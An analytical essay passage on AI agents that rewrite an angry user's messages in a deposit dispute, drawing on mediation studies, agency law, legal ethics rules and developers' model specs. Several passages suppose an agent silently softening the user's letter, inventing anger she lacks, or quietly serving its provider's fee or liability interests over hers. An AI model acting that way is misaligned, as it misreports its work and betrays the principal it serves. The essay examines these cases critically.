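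Another model scored the emotions in every message. After the AI mediator spoke, the average negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. The unmediated disputes are a useful comparison because people at their angriest often calm down a little even without a mediator.

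| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse | Mediator's messages per dispute | Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 7.1 | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – | – |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% | 6.2 | 7% |

The impasse rates do not differ significantly. With groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from the AI mediator lowering the impasse rate by about 25 percentage points, compared with no mediator, to raising it by about 11.

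The sellers wrote more calmly, but there is no good evidence that they settled more often. One reason may be that they did not calm down very much. The measure of negative emotion also combined anger with fear and sadness, and the model's scores for fear and sadness barely matched human ratings. Its anger scores matched them moderately well, but the difference in anger between the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

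The AI buyer may also have been unusually hard to settle with. More than half of the unmediated disputes ended without a settlement, compared with about one in five when two people argued over the jersey. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer so that there would be a quarrel to mediate, since many human buyers never show anger. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to disputes between two people.

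Besides soothing the two sides, the mediator proposed terms. In one dispute, it suggested that the buyer post a short apology while the seller removed a review and gave 20 percent store credit. When the two sides cared about different things, sellers earned more points with an AI mediator than with a human one. The result for both sides' combined points was only marginally significant, and Hale and Gratch did not compare it with having no mediator. Sellers may have calmed down because they finally had a concrete proposal, rather than because of the mediator's tone.

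The mediator in the experiment left both sides' words unchanged, so the experiment did not test softened messages. The mediator could also see how many points each side had given to each issue, whereas the tenant's agent knows only her priorities and has to find out the landlord's. Finally, the mediator was neutral, while the tenant's agent works for her, so the landlord has good reason to ask what she gains from any compromise it suggests.

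An earlier study is more favorable to AI mediation, but its evidence is weaker. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 people a jersey dispute up to the point where a mediator might step in, and 71 of them preferred a message from GPT-4 to one from a novice human. The evidence is weaker because these people judged whether the message looked helpful, and nobody in the dispute received it.

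The same researchers then had human novices mediate 98 live disputes. When the novices intervened at about the same points as GPT-4o would have, 11 percent of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29 percent when their timing was less similar. The trend was not statistically significant. It could also arise without any skill in mediation, because calm disputes usually settle and give neither a person nor a model much reason to intervene.

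### Polite rewrites in an argument about guns

Rewriting one side's messages is closer to what the tenant's agent would do. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test from October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The researchers recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun regulation for an online chat.

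In some pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant that intercepted their message at every other turn and offered three new versions. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and the rewrites changed the messages' tone but not their topics.

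The benefit went mainly to the partner, who saw only the reworded messages. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt "heard and understood". Their willingness to respect opponents' views in general also rose by 2.5 points, or about 6 in the longest chats. The people using the assistant did not rate the conversation significantly higher. Neither side changed its views on guns more than people in ordinary chats did. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

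Those gains are modest, though they came from rewording a few sentences with a model that is now very old. The bigger problem with applying them to the tenant is that nobody in these chats wanted anything from the other person. An AI can make a strident opinion about guns polite without hurting its author, but softening a demand for 1,200 can weaken it.

Later work has tested AI that does more than change tone. Hale, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tessler and others in which groups debating divisive topics found common ground more often with an AI mediator than with a human one. Here too the AI worked for the whole group, and the participants were looking for a shared position rather than dividing money.

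### Friendlier and tougher messages to a repair shop

Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone*, tested one-sided advice in a negotiation. They asked 1,532 people in the UK to imagine haggling with a shop over the price, warranty and delivery time of a bicycle repair. The shop had already conceded a lot. Each person wrote one sentence to the shop, and an assistant then advised them either to sound friendly to make a good impression or to sound assertive to get a good offer.

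The assistant gave advice and left any rewriting to the user. In the AI version, it classified the message's tone and recommended the opposite tone, sometimes highlighting a word that conflicted with the recommendation. Between 50 and 64 percent of people who got this advice changed their message, compared with 36 to 40 percent of those whose advice did not depend on what they had written.

In the first experiment, people were about as willing to follow advice to toughen a message as advice to soften it. In the second, they were somewhat more willing to toughen it (53 percent against 45 percent). If principals will follow advice in either direction, the tone of their letters may depend a good deal on which direction the developer makes the default.

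In a third experiment, 408 people took the role of the repair shop. Each read ten of the messages without knowing that an assistant was involved, and rated them on nine-point scales.

| Advice | What recipients rated | Original messages | After AI advice | After generic advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Sound assertive | Would make concessions | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

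Softening therefore improved the impression the customer made, and toughening made the shop less willing to concede. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected the opposite based on studies such as van Kleef's phone sale. They suggest that recipients may have found the negative tone inappropriate. The recipients also didn't need to reach a deal, so a tough customer was no threat to them.

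The changes in wording suggest another explanation, that recipients were reacting to an ultimatum as well as a tone. One customer was at first "a bit happy" and asked for the same warranty. After being advised to sound assertive, the same customer demanded a lower price or a longer warranty and threatened to go elsewhere. The landlord would likewise be reacting to both if an agent amplified the tenant's letter.

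Hagedorn and colleagues report results on willingness to concede only for the toughened messages. Those results give the tenant a reason not to harden her letter, but they don't show that softening it would bring a better offer, because a landlord can like a tenant more without offering her more money.

Softening the message also changed its content. One customer had called the shop's offers "almost unacceptable", but revised this to say that the offers had not met expectations, and added, "I appreciate your effort to reach a satisfactory middle ground". The new wording is more pleasant, but the shop also learns from it that the customer expects to compromise.

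### Software already in use

Companies sell softening tools to people who receive anger as well as to those who express it. In February 2026 the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank launched SoftVoice, which changes an aggressive caller's pitch and intensity in real time, but not the words, so that the call-centre worker hears a calmer voice. Since October 2026, Japanese employers have had to take measures to protect staff from abusive customers.

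In its own tests, SoftBank (2026) found that the processed voices scored more than 30 percent lower on an index of perceived anger, with no measurable harm to call quality or call handling time. Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) instead reports a 30 percent cut in employees' mental burden, a stronger claim that SoftBank's own account does not support. Neither source gives evidence on whether callers got their problems solved.

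A SoftBank official told reporters that harassment is often hard to separate from a legitimate complaint, and that it helps to remove "just the upsetting element" and leave the content alone. This is easier with speech than with writing. SoftVoice can make a caller who shouts "you're a thief" sound calm without changing the accusation, but the upsetting element in the tenant's text is the word itself, so removing it would change the content.

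The landlord could use a similar tool. If his own agent summarised the tenant's letter as a request for 1,200 by Friday, he would not see the insult, though she would still have sent it. This resembles the filter that Friedman and colleagues proposed for eBay complaints in 2004. Whoever runs the filter also decides what the recipient learns. A call-centre worker who hears a mildly displeased voice, for example, may not realise that the company is about to lose a customer.

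The messaging app OurFamilyWizard helps separated parents soften messages before sending them. Its ToneMeter feature flags negative wording in a draft, and its Writing Assistant suggests a calmer version. The parent can choose a tone, including "considerate", "neutral" and "direct", and can ignore the suggestion. The other parent never sees what the software flagged. The company says the assistant keeps the writer's meaning and important details, but it doesn't present test results to support this.

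Coram (2025) describes a similar bot from the British relationship charity Relate, paid for by a government fund for reducing conflict between parents. The bot reads a draft, such as a WhatsApp message to an ex-partner about childcare, and suggests clearer and more empathetic wording.

Both tools are sensibly designed, but these descriptions include no data on whether parents argue less. The Australian National University's project page *post separation parenting apps* raises the possibility that apps for separated parents can worsen conflict as well as reduce it, and that an app that suits one family may not suit another. Such apps also tend to keep a record that parents can export for a court, so a parent may write politely because a judge might read the messages. This makes it hard to tell how much a tone checker adds.

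*SpeakSoftly* (2026) provides some evidence from couples. It describes a system that intervenes when partners quarrel by text. The system draws on *nonviolent communication*, which teaches people to describe what happened, how they feel and what they need instead of blaming each other. Empathetic guidance had the largest effect on how people behaved and thought about the conflict. However, the patterns differed between simulated and real quarrels, which is a reason for caution about the role-played disputes over jerseys and bicycles.

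### What the landlord doesn't learn

A counterpart can judge from a person's anger how serious a grievance is, and a softened letter may leave that information out. The deposit case, with some invented numbers, illustrates how this could matter.

Suppose the landlord believes that 70 percent of tenants who complain about a deposit would really go to court. He also believes that 80 percent of those write angrily, while only 20 percent of the bluffers do. If he gets an angry letter, the chance that its author is serious is

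(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90.

A court case would cost him 1,050 on average, so he should be willing to pay up to about 950 to avoid a 90 percent risk of one. The tenant will accept as little as 900, so they can settle.

If he gets a calm letter, the same calculation gives

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

He should now pay no more than about 390. The tenant is as determined as before, but her agent has made her sound as if she is bluffing, and the two sides will probably end up in a hearing that neither wanted. If he realises that an agent softened the letter and would soften anyone's, he can't learn anything from the tone. He returns to his estimate of 70 percent and will pay up to 735, which is still too little.

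In the example, he has only tone to go on. But an agent that removes the anger can replace it with other evidence, such as a completed claim form or a filing date. He may learn more from a softened letter that includes these than from the original, since furious people often bluff. The danger is that an agent will remove the insult without noticing that it also conveyed information.

If the AI softens the message too much, the landlord may also conclude that the tenant is fairly content. In van Kleef's phone sale, happy buyers won smaller concessions than unemotional ones. If disputes work at all similarly, the tenant gives up less by sending a businesslike letter than a cheerful one.

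Hagedorn and colleagues cite several studies in which AI writing aids made people's messages more positive. In their own experiment, one customer kept a request for a £15 reduction but added thanks for the shop's help and appreciation of its offer. A tenant who has waited weeks for her deposit would not normally write to her landlord like that, and he might take it as a sign that she isn't very upset.

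### Courtesy that looks automated

The landlord may also stop believing the courtesy is sincere once he suspects that software produced it. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that typing out a feeling is already more deliberate than showing it on one's face. They expect that an AI whose declared purpose is to influence the reader could make the feeling seem even less authentic. According to the theory of emotions as social information, people draw fewer useful conclusions from an emotion they think is inauthentic, and respond more to how it makes them feel.

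Their experiment couldn't test this, because the recipients did not know about the assistant. Hale and Gratch also waited until afterwards to tell sellers which participants had been software. Much of the evidence that softening helps therefore comes from people who had no reason to suspect softening. The landlord, by contrast, may learn from the opening of the letter that an AI agent is writing for his former tenant.

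Knowing this might not do much harm, because a letter that openly comes from an agent, like a solicitor's letter, doesn't imply that the tenant chose each polite phrase. Ye and colleagues also found that people seem to mind hidden anger less than invented anger. Distrust seems more likely when the letter appears to be from the tenant herself and is warmer than she has ever been, especially if she then shouts at him on the phone. A plain letter gives him less to disbelieve, and any warmth in it could come from something she has decided, such as an offer to let him pay in two weeks.

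### Naming the anger

Many professional mediators would be wary of keeping the anger out altogether. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely. They also quote Picard and Siltanen, who call emotion "the pathway to discovering the values that are threatened" in a conflict. On this view, the tenant's anger is a clue to what she wants. If she is angry mainly because he accused her of wrecking the carpet, a payment of 1,000 may not end the dispute, but 950 and a retraction might.

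This advice comes from mediators, who are present when the anger comes out. They can stop an insult, ask what lies behind it, or take one side into another room. The landlord will read the letter alone, with nobody to explain that "thief" means the tenant feels humiliated. The mediators' view therefore better supports letting the tenant vent to her agent, and having the agent ask what upset her most, than sending her words unchanged.

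The agent can still tell him that she is angry, partly because the list of damage is missing, without calling him a thief. *ConflictLens* (2025), an AI tool for couples, trains users to do something similar. It analyses screenshots of a couple's arguments, then has the user practise with a simulated partner while it suggests ways to rephrase. One of these is "I-language", in which speakers describe their own reaction instead of the other person's faults.

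The experiments on anger in bargaining support this approach more than they may seem to. The best-known evidence that anger wins concessions is van Kleef's phone sale, in which the buyer said they were angry about an offer and never insulted anyone. When Steinel and colleagues had the buyer direct the anger at the seller instead, the advantage disappeared.

But those were negotiations over new deals, and naming anger may be riskier in a dispute. The eBay study can't settle this, because its software counted words like "hate" without distinguishing between people reporting a feeling and people attacking someone. A direct test would be to send landlords the same demand in three versions, with the anger left out, named or acted out, and compare how many paid.

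An agent that names the tenant's anger also has to address the accusation in "thief", which "my client is angry" leaves out. If the tenant means it, the agent could write, "She believes you know that you owe her this." The landlord won't like that, but he can answer it, for instance by sending photographs of the carpet. Naming the anger also lets the agent convey how strong it is, since "annoyed", "angry" and "furious" describe different degrees and none of them is an insult.

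Automated measures of tone may discourage agents from writing this way. The classifier that Kwon and colleagues used scored a conciliatory account of a grievance as very angry. An agent trained to keep such scores low could end up deleting the sentence about the missing list of damage along with the word "thief".

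## What does loyalty to the principal require?

An agent that removes the word "thief" from the tenant's letter may be serving her well or disobeying her. Courts and lawyers' associations have long had rules for human agents in that position. Those rules describe in detail what people can expect from someone who speaks for them, though they don't bind software the way they bind a lawyer.

### What a human agent owes

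In American law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The main guide to the rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It summarises case law and isn't a statute, but courts often follow it.

Under section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within the authority the principal has given and follow her lawful instructions. Under section 8.11, the agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that she would want or that matter to the work.

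When an instruction harms the principal, loyalty and obedience seem to conflict. Section 2.02 removes some of these conflicts with a rule for interpreting instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning counts. Otherwise the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. It has to reach a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and the boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others would have charged $100 or $75. The assistant probably had the authority to spend that much, because the choice was reasonable given the urgency and the lack of detailed instructions.

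The tenant also gave her order in a hurry and left out the details. If she has used the app before and complained when it repeated her outbursts, the agent knows that she doesn't want "thief" sent. If she is new to the app, the agent knows only that she is furious, that she wants her money, and that the landlord will get the message in writing. A reasonable assistant could conclude from this that she wants a strong letter and doesn't much care whether it includes the word "thief".

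The agent loses its freedom to soften the wording once the principal makes her wishes clear. If she reads a draft without "thief" and puts the word back, the agent disobeys her by taking it out again, even if the letter would work better without it. The same principle can also favor a softer letter, because the agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understands when it acts. If she dictates a message at midnight and writes "maybe that was harsh" at breakfast, the agent can't rely on the midnight version at nine.

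### How lawyers and clients divide the decisions

Lawyers, who sometimes have to calm their clients, work under more specific rules. The American Bar Association publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states have adopted in varying forms. Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives and decides whether to settle. The lawyer must consult the client about the means, but according to the official comments, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters.

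The tenant should therefore decide whether to demand 1,200. An agent that changes "all of it" to "most of it" is making that decision for her. The Friday deadline is closer to tactics, and a lawyer might suggest offering two more weeks in return for more money. But if she needs the money on Friday to pay the deposit on her next flat, the date is one of her objectives too.

The accusation is harder to classify. If she thinks "thief" will frighten the landlord into paying, the word is a means, and a lawyer could recommend a better one. If she wants him to hear what she thinks of him, calling him a thief is itself an objective. Her instruction fits either interpretation, so a lawyer would have to ask which she meant.

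The reason for softening a letter also matters. According to the comments, lawyers usually defer to clients on how much to consider other people who might suffer. A lawyer who cuts "thief" because it would make the landlord less willing to compromise is exercising tactical judgment, but cutting it to spare the landlord's feelings is a choice lawyers usually leave to the client. An AI agent could make the same edit for either reason.

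Lawyers don't have to be rude when a client asks them to be. Under the comments to Rule 1.3, which covers diligence, a lawyer can represent a client diligently without offensive tactics and can treat everyone involved with courtesy. If the tenant insists on a furious tone and her lawyer refuses, she can hire someone else. The lawyer can also withdraw if the disagreement is fundamental.

A lawyer who refuses a client's request has to be open about it. Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients informed and to explain matters well enough for clients to make decisions. If a client expects help that the rules forbid, the lawyer must also tell the client about that limit. So a lawyer who may not send the tenant's threat must tell the tenant, and can't just send a milder letter.

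The duty to inform also covers replies. Suppose the landlord writes, "Tell that lunatic she can have 950." Her lawyer has to report the offer promptly, unless she has already said how to answer such an offer. The comments allow a lawyer to delay some information if the client would probably react rashly, but not for the lawyer's own convenience or anyone else's. An agent following these rules might hold back the word "lunatic" until she has calmed down, but it would still report the offer of 950 promptly.

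Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to give candid advice, which may cover moral and economic considerations as well as the law. According to the rule's comments, they should do this even when the client won't like the advice. A lawyer could tell the tenant that the landlord may honestly believe she ruined the carpet, and that calling the landlord a thief would then be unfair as well as unwise. By that standard, an AI that flatters an angry user is a poor adviser, even if it writes exactly the letter she asked for.

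Finally, Rule 4.4 forbids a lawyer to use means that have "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden" someone else. A furious letter demanding 1,200 still has the purpose of recovering the money, so the rule doesn't forbid an angry tone. It would probably forbid a lawyer to keep sending insults after the landlord had paid. Whether it forbids acting on "I'll ruin him online" depends on what she plans to do. A warning that she will post an honest review puts pressure on him to pay, but a campaign to destroy his business after he has paid would only punish him.

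### Her words and her interests

These rules draw on two ideas of loyalty. One is that a loyal agent does what the principal says, and the other is that it does what serves her interests. Both lead to the same message for most instructions, but they can differ when she is angry.

| Part of the instruction | An agent loyal to what she says | An agent loyal to what serves her |
|---|---|---|
| "All of it" | Demands 1,200 | Demands 1,200, but looks for trades she might prefer |
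| "By Friday" | Presents Friday as the deadline | Finds out whether Friday matters, and may offer two more weeks for more money |
| "He's a thief" | Relays the accusation, in her words if she meant them literally | Says what he did wrong, unless she mainly wants him to hear the accusation |
| "I'll ruin him online" | Relays the threat as far as the law allows | Replaces it with a court filing date if that is more convincing |
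| Furious tone | Relays it | Dampens it if calm works better, and keeps or amplifies it if he would otherwise ignore her |

An agent loyal to its principal's interests won't always soften the message. Suppose a tenant writes, "Please be nice to him, I hate conflict," but her landlord assumes that nice people never go to court. An agent that follows her words will write politely, while one that pursues only her financial interests might invent anger she doesn't feel to convince him she might sue. She would probably be appalled to find out.

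Her interests also include more than money. In an earlier version of the deposit case, the tenant had lost her photographs, so going to court was worth only 500 to her. A calm letter was worth 740 on average. If an angry letter had a 40 percent chance of producing a settlement of 950, it would be worth

0.4 × 950 + 0.6 × 500 = 680.

An agent that counts only money should send the calm letter. But if telling the landlord off is worth 100 to the principal, the angry letter is worth 780 and is the better choice.

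Only the principal knows whether telling off her landlord is worth 100 to her. An agent can guess, but the agents in Anthropic's book trade often misjudged which books people preferred, and that is probably easier to guess than how much someone values telling off a landlord.

An agent can also fail her by just following her words. She chose them quickly, and she may not know that angry claims in disputes tend to draw angry replies, or that people react worse to anger directed at them than to anger directed at their offer. If the agent knows this and sends her message without telling her, it withholds something she would want to know.

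Under the Restatement, the agent is guided by the principal's interests where her words leave room for interpretation. If a lawful instruction is clear but seems unwise, the agent has to tell her why, then either follow it or stop acting for her. So if she has said only "tell him he's a thief", the agent has an argument for writing "she believes you know that you owe her this", unless she has already rejected that sentence.

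This approach gives human agents a lot of discretion, partly because consulting the principal is slow and expensive. A lawyer can't phone a client about every choice of words. An AI agent can show the tenant a draft in seconds, so it has much less excuse for guessing what she meant. It has more excuse when she can't reply in time, for example if the landlord's agent makes an offer at 3 a.m. that expires in a minute.

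### Messages an agent may not send

An agent doesn't have to follow unlawful instructions, and under the Restatement, a human agent who wrongs a third party is personally liable even when obeying the principal. The law on threats, defamation, harassment and deception therefore limits what an agent can send for the tenant, even at her request. The details vary by country and by US state.

A threat can be a crime even if the person making it is entitled to the money. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many US states have drawn, obtaining property by threatening to accuse someone of a crime or expose a damaging secret is theft. People have a defence if they honestly claim the money as restitution for the wrong they threaten to expose. A tenant who threatens to write about the deposit unless she gets it back would probably have this defence, but she wouldn't if she threatened to reveal the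 landlord's affair. In English law, her demand with menaces isn't blackmail if she believes that she has reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to reinforce it.

Other places are stricter, and acting for a client is no excuse. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court considered a letter in which a lawyer, Dean Mauro, threatened to publicise his client's rape accusation against the dancer Michael Flatley unless Flatley settled. The court held that Mauro's demands were extortion whether or not the accusation was true. It stressed that the facts were extreme, so most fierce demand letters are probably not extortion. But an agent that amplifies a threat moves its principal closer to committing extortion, perhaps without her knowing.

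Calling the landlord a thief can lead to a threat to report him to the police. California forbids its lawyers to threaten criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. The American Bar Association's ethics committee was more permissive in 1992, allowing lawyers to raise the possibility of charges that were well founded and related to the client's claim, as long as the lawyers did not suggest they could improperly influence the prosecution.

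Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. It normally applies only if a third person receives the statement, so a private letter calling the landlord a thief is much less risky than a public review that does the same. Courts also make allowances for heated language. In *Greenbelt v. Bresler* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that people who called a property developer's bargaining position "blackmail" at public meetings were not accusing him of a crime. A tenant who posts "thief" next to a precise account of a missing 1,200 would probably find it harder to argue that she was only venting.

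One angry letter will rarely count as harassment. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997, for example, requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions. Unlike a person, an AI agent can send an angry letter every hour without getting tired, so an instruction such as "don't let up until he pays" is riskier than it sounds.

The law sometimes restricts an agent more than its principal. The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids debt collectors to use abusive language or threaten action they don't intend to take, but it generally doesn't cover people collecting debts owed to them. The Act applies only to consumer debts, so it probably wouldn't protect a landlord who owes a deposit. But a company whose agents regularly collect unpaid loans from individuals could violate it by relaying insults that the Act would have let the lenders send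 themselves.

The rules on deception may allow lawyers to feign a client's anger. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact to third parties, but by convention, what a client will accept in a settlement doesn't usually count as a material fact. A lawyer could therefore write, "She won't take less than 1,150," when she would take 900, but couldn't write, "She has already filed her claim," if she hadn't. "My client is furious" seems closer to the first statement. If so, a lawyer can write a furious letter at a calm property manager's request without breaking the rule, though the landlord may trust neither of them if he finds out.

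### Does the law of agency fit software?

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law helps identify what can go wrong when people delegate tasks to AI. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which websites it may use, how often it should check back, or whether it can pass work to other agents. The tenant's instruction is much smaller but leaves out the same kinds of detail.

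Principals usually control human agents by giving them incentives, monitoring them and enforcing the rules. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

Desai and Riedl are more sceptical about applying agency law directly. Agency depends on two parties agreeing to the relationship, and software can't agree to anything. Agency law also disciplines agents by threatening them with lost pay, damages or prosecution, but these threats don't deter software. Neither does the threat of losing the right to practise, which a lawyer could face for writing an extortionate letter.

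Desai and Riedl still want developers to use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". They find that the computer-science theory of agents has no equivalent of the law's duty of loyalty or its rules on conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should add both when they train models to follow human values. Software could even meet some duties more reliably than people do, because a developer can build an agent that has to report what it did, while human agents have many chances to hide things from their principals.

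Other controls that Desai and Riedl recommend will help less with anger. They point out that an AI agent usually acts through another company's software interface, which permits only certain actions. A shop's interface, for example, can reject an order for a thousand pizzas. But a messaging interface accepts almost any text, including insults such as "thief", so the agent's judgment about wording has to come mainly from its training and instructions.

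These objections apply more to enforcing the duties than to the duties themselves. The tenant depends on her agent as a client depends on a lawyer, because it speaks for her to someone who can hurt her. She needs it to understand what she meant, tell her what it changed, and put her interests ahead of its maker's. She also needs someone to be responsible if it doesn't.

It is less clear who would be responsible for an agent's deal. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article in the legal trade press, asks whether it would be the organisation that deployed the agent, the AI provider or the person who wrote the agent's instructions. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed.

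By analogy, the landlord might hold the tenant to an offer her agent made without permission. The analogy is imperfect because Air Canada deployed the chatbot for its own customers, while the tenant is a consumer using someone else's product. She might try to recover her losses from the company behind the app, but Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to resemble those for current software, which disclaim any promise that the software will work perfectly.

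### What developers tell their models

Until courts or legislatures settle these questions, an agent's loyalties will depend largely on its developer's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of the current version, says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and should also understand people's intentions and values while remaining faithful to them.

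This sounds much like the Restatement's approach to interpretation, and it would let an agent consider whether the tenant really wanted the word "thief". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Model Spec covers how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. Another of the five values is care, which includes considering the circumstances of people whom the model's actions affect, who here include the landlord.

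Faithfulness to the tenant's intent may favor relaying her anger, while care for the landlord may favor dampening it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Whether to relay an insult that the user really wants to send is a difficult case.

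The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was more explicit about whose instructions count. OpenAI's own rules came first, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. Text the model merely read, such as a web page or a quoted message, had no authority by default, so the landlord could not give the tenant's agent orders by email. The lowest-ranking rules were defaults a user could override without saying so. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrode the default against swearing. "Let him have it" could plausibly override a default of politeness in the same way.

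But the tenant would have no such power over the company that built her app. If the company had told the model to keep every letter courteous, that instruction would outrank hers. OpenAI noted that users may not know about a developer's instructions, and that the two may have different goals. The current version still lets users direct the model only within limits that OpenAI and the developer set. A law firm can also insist on courteous letters, but under Rule 1.4 its lawyers would have to discuss that limit with a client who expected something harsher.

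In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. A letter that firmly demands 1,200 but leaves out the insult would follow that instruction. The passage doesn't settle what Claude should do if the tenant insists on the insult.

Anthropic seems to regard the question as open. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, describes Anthropic's consultations with law firms as an attempt to learn how they defend a client without crushing the other side. According to Colliander's account of the October 2026 Financial Times report, Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation, and how it can be suspicious enough of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The information came from unnamed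 people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

One of its ideas is a signed document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and rules. The tenant could use it to say in advance whether the agent may change her tone, which could resolve some of the ambiguity in an angry instruction. It would work less well if she signed it without reading it, as most people do with terms of service.

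Anthropic's researchers have compared AI agents with human brokers. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. When a client gives angry instructions, that test would matter more than negotiating skill.

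An agent that shows consideration for the other side may do only slightly worse for its principal. Colliander reports that the tough agents' advantage in the book trade was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, a human agent who knowingly accepted a worse book without the principal's consent, as some of the cooperative agents did, would breach the duty of loyalty, however small the loss.

### The provider's own interests

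The company that supplies the agent has interests of its own. In 2025, OpenAI listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A provider has reason to keep its software from sending threats and accusations, since a journalist might print them and a landlord who received them might sue.

The provider's caution about lawsuits often protects the tenant too, since she doesn't want to be sued either. Their interests differ if she wants to post an honest but damning review of a landlord known for suing his critics. She may think the review is worth the risk, but the provider shares that risk and gains little. An agent that tones the review down for that reason puts the provider's interests ahead of hers.

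A provider can also benefit when its agent amplifies anger. Flattery makes people more eager to use a model again, so a company that wants the tenant to come back has a reason to let its agent agree that the landlord is a thief.

The way a service charges could also put its interests in conflict with hers. If it takes a share of each settlement and nothing from a court award, it earns more when she accepts 850 than when she files a claim worth 900 to her. Its agent could make a settlement more likely by softening her letters and making her landlord's replies sound more reasonable than they were.

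Rule 1.7 requires a client's informed consent, confirmed in writing, when there is a significant risk that a lawyer's own interests will limit their work for the client. Even then, the lawyer can take the case only if they reasonably conclude that they can still represent the client properly. The tenant may never learn of a similar conflict, because a polite draft looks the same whether the agent softened it for her sake, the landlord's or the company's.

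## Is it wrong to soften someone's anger without asking?

Suppose the tenant's agent acts only in her interest. It drops "thief" from her message without telling her, because it predicts that tomorrow she will be glad the landlord never read the word. This is *paternalism*, or interfering with someone's choice for their own good. People often forgive it in a friend who promises to pass on a furious message and then delivers a milder one.

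### The case for softening unasked

The argument for softening someone's anger without asking is that anger usually passes quickly, and angry people misjudge what they will want later. On this view, a good agent serves its principal's settled wishes rather than a passing impulse, so it should send a letter she will approve of once she is calm. Asking her first would achieve little, because she would answer in anger.

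Some evidence suggests that anger is brief. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) groups it with hunger, pain and drug craving as a "visceral factor", a state that feels good or bad in itself and changes what a person wants. Such states change faster than tastes do and tend to subside, which is probably why high-pressure salespeople insist on a decision today. In *Which emotions last longest and why* (Verduyn and Lavrijsen, 2015), students recalled emotional episodes, and sadness lasted far longer than anger. But emotions also lasted longer when the event was important and people kept going over it. The tenant is still missing 1,200, so her anger may well return every time she checks her bank balance.

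The evidence that people choose badly in such states is stronger, though much of it concerns hunger and addiction. Loewenstein argues that an intense visceral factor narrows attention to whatever would relieve it, to the present, and to oneself, so that people will give up a great deal for a little relief. A furious tenant might turn down 1,000 for the satisfaction of insulting the man who offered it.

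The impatience is selective, however. In Loewenstein's account, hungry people want food now, but they would probably make the same choices as anyone else between money today and money next week. If anger works the same way, the tenant's wish to hurt the landlord tonight is suspect, but her wish to be paid by Friday may be sound. That would justify changing the insult but not the demand. Loewenstein also thinks people handle weak visceral factors fairly well, so a mildly annoyed tenant doesn't need her agent to intervene.

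*Fear, Anger, and Risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that angry people judged risks more optimistically than fearful people did. Like flattery from an AI, anger might therefore also make the tenant overestimate her chance in court and reject an offer that she would accept when calm. Softening her letter won't correct that mistake, so the agent would have to talk to her about her chances.

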